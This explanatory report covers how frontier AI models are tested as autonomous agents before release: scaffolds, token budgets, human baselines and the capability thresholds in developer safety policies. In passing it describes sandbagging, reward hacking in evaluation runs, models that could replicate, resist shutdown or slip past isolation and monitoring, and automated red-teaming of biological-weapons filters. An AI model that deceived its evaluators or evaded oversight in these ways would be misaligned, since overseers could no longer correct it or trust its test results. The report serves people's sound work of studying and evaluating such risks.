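# How AI models are tested as autonomous agents before release, and why they were judged below human level

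## What is tested when a model is run as an agent before release?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities are at or near the best of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other companies build these models and run safety tests on them before release. Many of the tests are plain questions and answers. In agent tests, evaluators give the model a computer and a goal, let it work alone, and compare its results with those of skilled people on the same task. Since 2023, these results have helped companies decide whether to release a model and how strongly to safeguard it.

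### One task, from instruction to score

A language model on its own produces only text. Engineers turn it into an agent by adding a scaffold, or harness, which is software that runs the model's text as commands, returns the results and manages the model's memory. The agent is the model running in a loop with this software. It outputs an action, receives the result and outputs the next action until it stops or uses up its budget.

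Suppose evaluators want to know whether a new model, run as an agent, can repair software. They prepare a task environment: an isolated computer with a small invoicing program on it, a written instruction, and a rule for scoring. The instruction is to fix a bug that makes the total wrong whenever a customer uses a voucher. The agent lists the files, opens the one that does the arithmetic, and runs the program on a sample order, which produces a total that is too high. It finds that the code adds tax to the full price before subtracting the voucher. It swaps the two steps, runs the sample again, and reports that it has finished. A scoring program then runs the repaired code on twenty orders that the agent never saw, and the agent passes only if all twenty totals are correct.

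A single pass shows little, because the same model may take a different route on the next attempt. So the evaluators run the task ten times and count, say, seven passes. To put that 70% in context, they pay several programmers to make the same repair on the same computer. The programmers take about 25 minutes, so the evaluators can say that the agent succeeds seven times in ten on a job that takes a programmer that long. The developer reports results of this kind, mostly from much harder tasks, in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests and safety findings.

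### Can it, and would it?

Developers often call this work red-teaming, a term from military exercises in which one team plays the enemy. On the web page of its *Frontier Red Team*, Anthropic describes the job as stress-testing AI systems to learn the full extent of what they can do. In this kind of red-teaming, the model is the agent, and the evaluators want to find out what harm it could do.

The same word also covers using agents to attack another model or its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), for example, describes building an automated system to search for ways past the company's own biological-weapons filters.

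Evaluators also distinguish capability, which is what a model can do when someone pushes it to try, from propensity, which is what it tends to do of its own accord. In a capability test of hacking, they tell the agent to break into a machine and record whether it gets in. In a propensity test, they give the agent a harmless task and watch for actions that nobody asked it to take.

Most of the agent tests that bear on release have been capability tests. This is a sound place to start, because if a model cannot carry out sabotage, developers don't need to determine whether it would. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing catastrophic risk, follows the same order. While the risk of sabotage is merely plausible, a developer's case for safety may rest heavily on what its models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects the case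 to also need other support, including monitoring and evidence that the models lack the propensity to deceive or manipulate.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because a capability score depends on the effort behind it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's counterpart to Anthropic's policy, covers sandbagging, in which a model behaves so differently under evaluation that the result does not reflect its performance in real conditions. OpenAI treats sandbagging as a matter of both ability and propensity. Its remedy is either better elicitation (the prompting, tooling and tuning that evaluators use to get a model's best performance on a test) or a deliberately high estimate of what the model could have scored.

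### The abilities that evaluators test most

Agent tests concentrate on three abilities: acting and replicating without human help, doing AI research, and hacking.

The worry about replication is that a developer could lose control of a model, because it could not easily switch off copies that pay for their own computers outside its servers. OpenAI defines "autonomous replication and adaptation" as the ability to survive, make copies, resist shutdown and acquire the resources to keep going, while committing crimes that add up to severe harm. In April 2025 OpenAI removed this ability from the group for which it sets formal thresholds, saying that the account of how it would lead to harm was not yet mature enough. It did the same with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a person directing it.

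Companies closely watch models' ability to do AI research because models that improve other models could develop new abilities, and new dangers with them, faster than anyone can check for them. Training a neural network harms nobody directly, but OpenAI is concerned that its current oversight would no longer be enough to identify and contain new risks. Anthropic adds that faster AI research could very quickly bring on every other threat in its policy, including the chemical and biological ones.

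Hacking is the most familiar of the three. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the risk as large-scale, sophisticated attacks, made more likely because AI lowers the barrier for attackers or increases the damage they can do. The *Preparedness Framework* raises a second concern, about the tests themselves. A model that combined strong hacking with long-range autonomy might get around OpenAI's isolation and monitoring, and the company could then be unable to track all the other risks.

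All three companies also set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The concern there is largely the help a model gives a person, and tasks that an agent does alone on a computer measure less of that help.

### Who runs the tests

Developers run most of these tests because they have the unreleased model, the staff and the computing power. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes one company's routine. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external deployment, and again if a later version improves enough to undermine the earlier conclusion. It sets "alert thresholds" below the dangerous level so that it gets a warning before a model can cross that level between two assessments. It also tries to test the model with the scaffolding and computing power that people would probably use with it after release.

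METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the best-known outside evaluator of models' autonomy and ability to do AI research. Its staff ran early agent tests on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, also test models, usually by agreement with the developers. Both focus mostly on national security, and hacking is a large part of that focus.

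Outside reviewers can reach their own conclusions and still depend on the developer for evidence. In November 2026, METR published an analysis of how fast Anthropic was developing its systems. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR to review internal data and interview staff. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said METR had complete independence in reaching its conclusions. He also said Anthropic had redacted a lot, and he acknowledged that this made METR's work harder for others to check.

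### Thresholds in units of human work

Test results matter for release because of frontier safety policies, a type of document that METR proposed in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first one to September of that year, and a 2025 edition counts twelve developers with such a policy. Most of these policies centre on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary.

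Policy writers mostly use human work as the standard for deciding how much AI research ability is too much. The three largest developers each have a threshold for something close to full automation of their own research.

| Developer and threshold | Human yardstick | Condition on cost | Measure of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: AI self-improvement, Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | None | Alternative route: a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |
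| Anthropic: automated R&D | Models that could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" | Within a factor of 5 | Alternative route: double the baseline rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation |
| Google DeepMind: ML R&D automation, level 1 | Models that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that improves AI capabilities | Roughly comparable | None here; a separate level covers substantial acceleration |

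The three companies set different bars for comparison with humans. OpenAI requires an agent better than people, Anthropic requires parity with a whole research staff, and Google DeepMind requires parity with any single team. The cost conditions also matter, since an agent that could do a researcher's job at a hundred times the salary would meet OpenAI's wording but neither of the others. OpenAI's text is the oldest, dating from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was on the way.

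To illustrate its measure of speed, Anthropic supposes that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their methods become 3 times as efficient, for a total gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Progress compounds, so two such years yield a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times. "Double the rate" means achieving that 81-fold gain in one year. The baseline has to include the fastest progress that Anthropic saw over at least three model generations without much help from AI. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough on its own, because twice the research effort need not bring twice the progress.

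No task environment contains a year of work by a research staff, so evaluators give agents pieces of research or engineering that take a person hours or days, and use the results to judge whether a model has reached the threshold. If an agent keeps failing at a four-hour piece of the job, it is a long way from replacing the people who do the whole job. Success is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the agent can do four-hour pieces. For this reason, Google DeepMind can also consider how much its own work has sped up when it assesses a model's ability to do AI research.

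### From "below human level" to release

The argument for release rests on the premise that causing a particular severe harm requires a particular ability, such as the ability to do a competent research team's work. In tests, the model does worse than people on much smaller pieces of that work. The model therefore lacks the ability, and the developer may release it without the safeguards that ability would require.

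Google DeepMind considers a model that reaches none of its capability levels an acceptable risk for deployment, because the model should not have the capabilities needed to contribute substantially to a severe harm. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that "our models' own limitations" had until then given it confidence that its releases were safe in the areas it tracked. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model whose capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

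While the gap is wide, this is a good argument, and probably the best one available, because it doesn't depend on trusting the model's intentions or the strength of a filter. It does assume that the tests drew out the model's best work and that the harm requires human-level ability. The policies themselves give reason to doubt that the second assumption always holds. Anthropic's separate threshold for AI systems that could commit sabotage from inside an important organisation requires only "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge, together with extensive access. Google DeepMind has a similar lower level for stealth and awareness of the model's own situation. An agent could meet either threshold and still be a poor research scientist. A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for hacking if it can automate a whole operation against "reasonably hardened targets", even if a human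 expert would have done it better.

The human level used for comparison has also changed. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) mentions an early autonomy benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In March 2025 the company set one threshold at the full automation of entry-level AI research and another at a dramatic acceleration of progress. The 2026 text replaces the entry-level researcher with the entire research staff. A critic could say that Anthropic raised the threshold as models approached it. This criticism has some merit, although the sabotage threshold now covers some of the capabilities below the new level.

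Anthropic has also changed how it uses capability thresholds. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the older policy as a set of capability levels, each with the safeguards required to keep risk acceptable. Since February 2026, the company has published risk reports in which it argues about whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A finding that a model is below a threshold is now one part of that argument.

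By then it had become harder to conclude that a model was below a capability threshold. That same month Anthropic judged its model Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the entry-level research threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out with confidence was increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra, and on 1 September it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. So for hacking, the case for releasing Astra had to rest on safeguards.

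Anthropic has since also declared its research threshold met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models rather than on an agent passing a test. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the declaration from a stock-market filing of 10 November 2026. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company had judged that the model itself did not meet the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain.

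## How is a model turned into an agent, and how much does the set-up change the result?

The agent that repaired the invoicing program was a model combined with a scaffold, and its score of seven in ten reflects both. With a different scaffold, or half as much time, the same model might pass three times or all ten. Evaluators have to choose a set-up before they can measure anything, and some of their disagreements about what a model can do are really about the set-up.

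### The loop, step by step

A run starts when the scaffold sends the model a block of text containing the instruction, a short description of the situation, and a list of tools with the format for using them. For the invoicing task, the tools would probably be a command line, a text editor and a way to run Python code.

The model answers with more text, some of which may be reasoning about what to try. The scaffold extracts the tool call from this text. The call is a few lines in a fixed format that give the name of a tool and its input, such as the command that lists the files in a folder. The scaffold runs the command in the task environment and adds the output, such as a list of files or an error message, to the record of the run. It then sends the model the updated record, and the model produces its next call.

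The record is also the agent's memory. A model retains nothing from one call to the next, so at step 40 it has access to step 3 only if step 3 is still in its input. This becomes a problem on long tasks, because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take in at once. For several models of early 2026, the limit is 200,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An agent that opens large files can reach that limit well before it finishes the task.

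The simplest remedy is truncation, which deletes the oldest steps. With compaction, the model instead summarises the earlier steps and continues from the summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), started compaction at 130,000 tokens. Some form of memory management is close to essential. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a scaffold for long everyday tasks and tests it with various parts removed. Memory management stayed on throughout, because without it the agent overflowed its window or lost track of its work and could not finish.

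The loop ends when the agent submits its work or reaches a limit on tokens, time or steps. Zheng and colleagues allowed 200 steps and two hours. Evaluators also choose how many submissions to accept. Many tests allow only one, but McFadyen and colleagues let an agent submit up to 999 times, and stopped it early if three submissions in a row amounted to the same answer.

### Four scaffolds

METR has made most of its measurements with two scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. ReAct is the plain loop described above.

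The Triframe scaffold makes the model deliberate before every action. METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, a February 2025 report on a Chinese company's model, describes one version. The model first writes a plan, then proposes three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it, so that the options vary. The model rates each of the six commands twice on a scale from −2 to 2, and the scaffold runs the one with the highest average.

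Anthropic sells Claude Code to programmers, and OpenAI sells them Codex. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code can also start subagents, which are helper runs of the model that search a body of code or plan the next steps. Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, including an instruction to keep a to-do list on long tasks. Each company has also tuned its product to its own models.

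METR (2026) found no statistically significant difference when it ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, or OpenAI's GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. To see how much luck could matter, it drew many random samples from its results and repeated the comparison on each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

A likely reason is that people use these products interactively and often check the work, while nobody checks it during METR's tasks. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code followed a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor only at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. METR also acknowledges that its adaptation of the two products was rough, and that it tested GPT-5 rather than the version made for Codex. METR could have missed a moderate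 advantage for the commercial products.

### One evaluation, from access to published result

METR describes its procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Staff first get access to the model and find out how it behaves. If the model is unreleased, they also have to restrict who can use it and work around unfamiliar faults in the connection to it.

The next step is elicitation, in which METR uses a small "dev set" of tasks to pick a scaffold and remove spurious failures, meaning those caused by the set-up rather than the model. In a typical case, from the comparison with Claude Code and Codex, the scoring program rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and METR had to rescore those runs.

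Testers measure the agent's performance on a larger, separate test set. A scaffold adjusted until it passes twenty particular tasks is partly fitted to those tasks, so a score on them would overstate the agent's ability.

METR launches six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 runs in total, each with a limit on tokens and time. For DeepSeek-V3 the limits were 2 million tokens and 10 hours. All the runs could in theory finish in a day, but METR has to restart runs when the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards, language models, keyword searches and staff flag runs that may contain reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high score by exploiting the scoring rule instead of doing the task. Several people review the flagged runs and correct the scores, and METR checks whether the agents had enough tokens. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

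METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max under a non-disclosure agreement and noted that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. The assessment also relied partly on what OpenAI told METR about elicitation and the abilities OpenAI expected the model to have. So an outside evaluation can depend on the developer's word that nobody inside the company has found a much better way to run the model.

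### Why a failure proves less than a success

If an agent breaks into a test server, the model can do so. If it fails, the evaluators know only that the model failed with the scaffold, tools and budget they gave it and the effort they put in. It might have succeeded with a better set-up. The difference between how well a model performed in a test and how well it would have performed with a better set-up is called the elicitation gap.

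Nobody can show that a better set-up wouldn't improve a model's results, because that would mean ruling out every improvement anyone might think of. METR made this point about DeepSeek-V3. METR's basic scaffold worked for most leading models but was not enough for DeepSeek-V3, which tended to repeat the same action. Switching to another scaffold, Triframe, improved the results significantly. METR spent less time on DeepSeek-V3 than on other models and guessed, but could not confirm, that more work wouldn't have changed the results much.

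Justifying release because a model scored "below human level" requires knowing what the model cannot do, but the test shows only what one team could not get it to do in a couple of weeks. After release, thousands of people will try, for as long as they like. If the model deliberately underperformed, the gap between its score and what it can do would be even wider, and a better scaffold would not necessarily close it. The usual answer is to add a safety margin by treating the model as somewhat more capable than its score, as METR's example protocol suggested in 2024. To choose a sensible margin, evaluators need some idea of how large the gap tends to be.

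### What a better scaffold adds

METR (2024) made an early attempt to measure the effect of set-up by running versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks. The raw model, trained only to continue text, succeeded on 5% of them in a simple scaffold. OpenAI's post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and use tools, raised this to 30%. METR then wrote better tools and prompts, and had the model generate eight possible actions at each step, from which a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. These changes raised the score to 38%, but the 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

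METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model much once it has had competent training as an agent. It also noticed that a scaffold can easily make a model perform worse. Two popular open-source scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model. The models in the study are long obsolete. METR now estimates that GPT-4 can handle tasks that take a person up to a few minutes, while Claude Opus 4.5 can handle tasks that take up to several hours.

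METR's later results mostly fit the 2024 conclusion. When METR moved its tests from its own software to AISI's in January 2026, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. The overall differences were small, though two of the models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher in the old software, apparently because its scaffold and prompts happened to suit them.

Other researchers have found much larger effects. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on GAIA. GAIA is a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. One scaffold was plain ReAct, another had the model write a complete plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. On the harder questions, the choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by 28 percentage points and GPT-5.5's by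 only 6.

Starace preregistered a prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold, but Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the study, depended on it more. This is a reason to doubt that the elicitation gap will close by itself as models improve.

The 28-point difference probably overstates the scaffold's effect. A software fault spoiled many of the Opus runs, and the difference falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct agent also had a different web tool from the other two, which may account for part of the difference. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, which few people would do for a hard task. The study is better evidence that scaffolds can have large effects than of how large those effects usually are.

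Results on WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that mix desktop applications with the command line, show a pattern that could not have appeared in METR's comparison. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the official scores of two models in four scaffolds. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI makes the OpenClaw and Hermes Agent scaffolds.

| Tasks passed on WeaveBench | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | Codex |
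|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 28.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 33.3% | 31.6% | 35.1% |

Testing both models only in Claude Code would suggest that Opus is nearly three times as good as GPT-5.5, while testing them only in Codex would favor GPT-5.5 by almost the same ratio. Each model does best in its own company's product, slightly worse in OpenClaw, and far worse in the rival company's product. METR never tested a model in a rival's product. Together, the two sets of results suggest that a scaffold tuned to a model improves its results little over a decent general one, but a scaffold tuned to a different model can hide most of what it can do.

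Ma and colleagues also present their own scaffold. In each round, a manager sets one subtask, an executor carries it out starting from a clean context window, and an auditor inspects the computer to see what changed. The same model plays all three roles. With Alibaba's Qwen 3.7-Plus, the scaffold raised the pass rate on WeaveBench from 51.8% in Claude Code to 80.7%, and on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, from 69.7% to 77.2%. The researchers work for Alibaba and were testing their own invention, so they had every reason to get the best from it. The figures are therefore poor evidence of what an average user would see, but this matters less for the elicitation gap, which concerns what a motivated person could get out of the model.

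Zheng and colleagues found that adding structure to their agent, by splitting tasks into parts and checking the final product, raised its score from 0.771 to 0.821 out of 1 but nearly doubled the average time per task, from 28 minutes to 54. The simpler version did better on 12 of the 104 tasks.

### What repeated attempts add

If an agent passes a task 70% of the time and every attempt is independent, the chance that three attempts all fail is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, so the chance of at least one pass is 97.3%. The 97.3% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs to get in only once.

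Real agents gain less than this from repetition because their failures are not independent. METR reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. More attempts help only with the remaining tasks.

The set-up can partly make up for a weaker model. In its tests of AI research ability, METR gave DeepSeek-V3 many separate half-hour runs at each problem and kept the best result. With 16 hours of such runs, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as OpenAI's stronger o1 did with a budget of one hour.

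Keeping the best result requires some way of recognising it. McFadyen and colleagues therefore ran their tests in two forms. In both, the agent could submit repeatedly and was told that its answer had been saved, but only in the second was it told whether the answer was correct. Resubmitting raised scores on every test. Knowing whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks.

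Whether such feedback is fair depends on the ability being tested. A hacker finds out at once whether a password works, so an agent in a hacking test should be able to find out too. A researcher with a new idea has no one to score it, so an agent that gets hundreds of scored guesses has an easier task.

### What a larger budget adds

AISI's results from 2026 show that the token limit is one of the choices that most affect a test's result, though for some years it looked like a technical detail.

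In March, AISI reported that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate on its hacking tasks. If a doubling added 3 points, going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, a little over four doublings, would add about 13. The next 3 points would require a budget of 100 million tokens.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how the token budget affected particular results. Agents solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only with a budget of 10 million tokens or more, and some tasks needed as many as 50 million. AISI also calculated time horizons. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would take, that it can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, the best models' horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Another recent model's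 horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

Across its own tasks and METR's, AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows as a power of the time a person needs, with an exponent between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore takes the agent between 5 and 10 times as many tokens. A fixed token limit cuts off long tasks but not short ones, and the long tasks are needed to judge whether an agent can do a day's work. AISI's simulated network attack "The Last Ones" would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could complete it with a budget below 30 million tokens. About a year earlier, METR had limited DeepSeek-V3 to 2 million tokens.

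More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are greatest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code, and small where it gets little or no feedback. Even in software, though, METR found that raising the budget of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million barely changed the measured time horizon.

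AISI also found that newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones. Among models released in the year before its study, the upward trend in time horizons on hacking tasks was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the same limit from year to year will therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last. AISI recommends replacing the single score with a curve that shows success at every budget up to the largest one tried. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the final score is a lower bound. If it has flattened, more tokens alone would probably not have raised the score, though a better scaffold still might.

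### One model, two scores

A dispute over the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark drew public attention to these issues. In this benchmark, from the nonprofit ARC Prize, an agent plays unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal itself. People can solve all of the games, and an agent scores higher the fewer actions it needs compared with people.

ARC Prize at first tested every model with a deliberately minimal scaffold. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) objected that this scaffold severely hindered its models. The scaffold discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games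 with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other replaces deletion with compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, so the two settings alone narrowed the gap with people from about 35 points to 10.

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both conditions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter" that uses OpenAI's own memory features. In the table below, reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

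| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher with its memory intact and no extra reasoning than it did in its best Standard harness result, and it cost less to run. The small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little because ARC Prize scores a single run rather than averaging several.

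One argument for using 62.7%, Astra's score with the Standard harness, is that ARC Prize wants to measure the intelligence of the model, not of the engineers who built software around it. ARC Prize believes that a truly general AI should manage with the minimal interface. It also had reason to distrust custom scaffolds. The Decoder described a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, in a hand-built scaffold, scored 97.1% on the game the scaffold was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. A common scaffold also makes models from different companies comparable. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large jump.

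OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and sells them that way, so a test that discards that reasoning measures a product nobody uses. The Duke result doesn't count against this argument, because the scaffold in that test contained a strategy for a particular game, while the adapter contains nothing about any game, only documented features that any developer can switch on. Human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago, and would presumably play badly if they didn't.

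ARC Prize now publishes both scores, one to compare models under identical conditions and the other to show how well a model does with its maker's features. That is reasonable for a league table. The higher score is the better guide for a safety evaluation, which is concerned with what people could get the model to do once they have it. Using the 62.7% to argue that Astra could not do something assumes that its customers will leave two settings switched off.

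## How is human performance on the same tasks measured?

The programmers' 25 minutes on the invoicing repair is an example of a human baseline, and evaluators call the people they hire to set one baseliners. The number depends on who the baseliners are, how much they already know about the job, how evaluators pay them, and how evaluators treat failed attempts. Changing one of these can make the same agent look several times closer to human performance, or further from it.

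### Four ways to compare an agent with a person

The best-known results come from timing how long people take to complete tasks, then finding how long a task, in human time, an agent can manage. The same unit applies to a three-second choice between files and an eight-hour programming job, so a single scale can cover models released years apart. Evaluators can see from the result how much human labour a successful run could replace. The measure leaves out what the agent spent, and because runs are scored only as pass or fail, an excellent repair counts the same as a barely adequate one.

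Some tasks, such as making a program run as fast as possible, have no fixed end point. For these, evaluators can give agents and people the same amount of time and compare their scores. Which group scores higher may depend on the time allowed. In METR's 2024 tests on AI research tasks, agents outscored human experts when each had two hours, but the experts scored higher when each had eight. Giving both the same time also doesn't equalize effort, because an agent can produce far more code in an hour than a person can.

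Evaluators can avoid that problem by giving agents and people equal budgets, since wages, tokens and computing power all have a price. The comparison shows whether a company gets more improvement per dollar from an agent or from a person. It requires estimating what people would have achieved with the same budget, which is hard. An agent that achieves less per dollar than a person may still be dangerous if its user doesn't care about the cost.

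The remaining method is blind preference, in which an expert picks the better of two finished products without knowing which one a person made. The expert can notice things a scoring program would miss, such as whether a colleague could maintain the code. But the choice is only relative, so both products may be bad, and a high win rate can hide occasional severe failures.

The result also depends on the judge. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, had people grade agents' and contractors' repairs to METR's own software from 0 (wrong in its basic approach) to 1 (ready to use). This grading required the same kind of judgement as choosing between two products. Scores from different maintainers, who look after the software, had a correlation of 88–91%, compared with only 50–60% for outside contractors.

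### Who the baseliners were and what they did

Most of the tasks longer than one minute in METR's time measurements come from HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), a set of tasks in software, machine learning, security and general reasoning. Kwa and colleagues used 97 of them, ranging from one minute to 30 hours. In one, the baseliner gets example files, works out how to convert data from one format to another, and writes a program to do it. The study lists this task at 56 minutes.

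The baseliners were professionals in software, machine learning or security with about five years' experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. David Rein, who led the work on HCAST, says in an interview with Filan (2026), *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, that METR wanted people who might plausibly do the task at work. Timing random people off the street would not be very useful, he says, because they don't do such jobs.

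Filan worried that this measure ignores how rare a skill is. People who can solve a simple differential equation need perhaps a couple of minutes, about as long as people who can multiply two-digit numbers need for a multiplication. The two tasks get the same length, even though far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to factor expertise out. Models already answer questions that only specialists can answer, and still struggle with ordinary errands. He thinks time more closely tracks the number of actions a job requires. So a time horizon is meant to measure how much work an agent can string together, not how rare the necessary skill is.

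Baseliners worked in the same kind of computer environment as the agents, and METR generally gave both the same instructions and tools. The instructions ran from a sentence or two to a few paragraphs, sometimes with code, data or documentation. Baseliners tried to reach a target score as fast as possible. They could not use AI tools on HCAST tasks, and METR recorded their screens and audio to catch cheating.

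In *Against the METR graph*, a critique of these measurements, Nathan Witkin reports that 140 people made 563 attempts at HCAST tasks, or about four each. METR paid them $50–100 an hour, plus bonuses worth $25–150 an hour. A baseliner who succeeded at a task received a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time all baseliners had spent on it. The fastest also received the full hourly rate times that average.

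Kwa and colleagues added 66 very short tasks and seven long research tasks, and in total used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR employees did the very short tasks in a separate program because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, too much to time a two-second task accurately.

### Combining several times into one

Suppose three baseliners finish the same task in 20, 60 and 180 minutes. METR averages the times using the geometric mean. It multiplies 20 × 60 × 180 to get 216,000, then takes the cube root, which is 60 minutes. The ordinary average would be about 87 minutes.

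The geometric mean treats differences as ratios. The slowest person took three times as long as the middle one and the fastest took a third as long, so the two cancel out. If the slowest had taken 360 minutes, the ordinary average would rise by an hour, to 147 minutes, but the geometric mean would rise only to about 76. Completion times tend to spread out in ratios, with a few people taking several times as long as the rest. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts models' success better than the ordinary average.

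Thomas Kwa, one of the study's lead authors, estimates in a list of caveats published by METR (2026) that using the ordinary average would raise the times by only about 25%.

### Failed attempts

METR calculates a task's length only from successful attempts. For the HCAST tasks in the 2025 study, it kept 286 of about 460 attempts. If one baseliner finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after five, METR records it as a two-hour task, although the failures suggest it's harder than that.

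*Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR in effect stopped most attempts at eight hours. A task that takes people anywhere from 1 to 10 hours would therefore get about the same recorded length as one that takes 1 to 100, because only the quick successes count in either case.

Kwa and colleagues left the failures out partly because many seemed to show little about the task itself. In these cases the baseliner lacked the right expertise or stopped for no clear reason, perhaps out of boredom. The bonuses also gave people a reason to guess quickly or drop a task for one that would pay better. Survival analysis, a method from medical research, could use the failures by treating a five-hour failure as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. Rein says METR would need more attempts per task to do this well.

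On the longer tasks, often fewer than half of the human attempts succeeded, so dropping failures distorts the results most there. Kwa and colleagues expect that their lengths for these tasks are too short, which makes agents look less capable than they are. For a decision about release, underestimating an agent's capability is more worrying than overestimating it.

They also scored the baseliners as if they were agents, counting every attempt as a pass or a failure and finding the task length at which people succeed half the time. This length, the human horizon, was about an hour and a half, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. In the same study, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes, so on a literal reading it had already overtaken the people METR hired.

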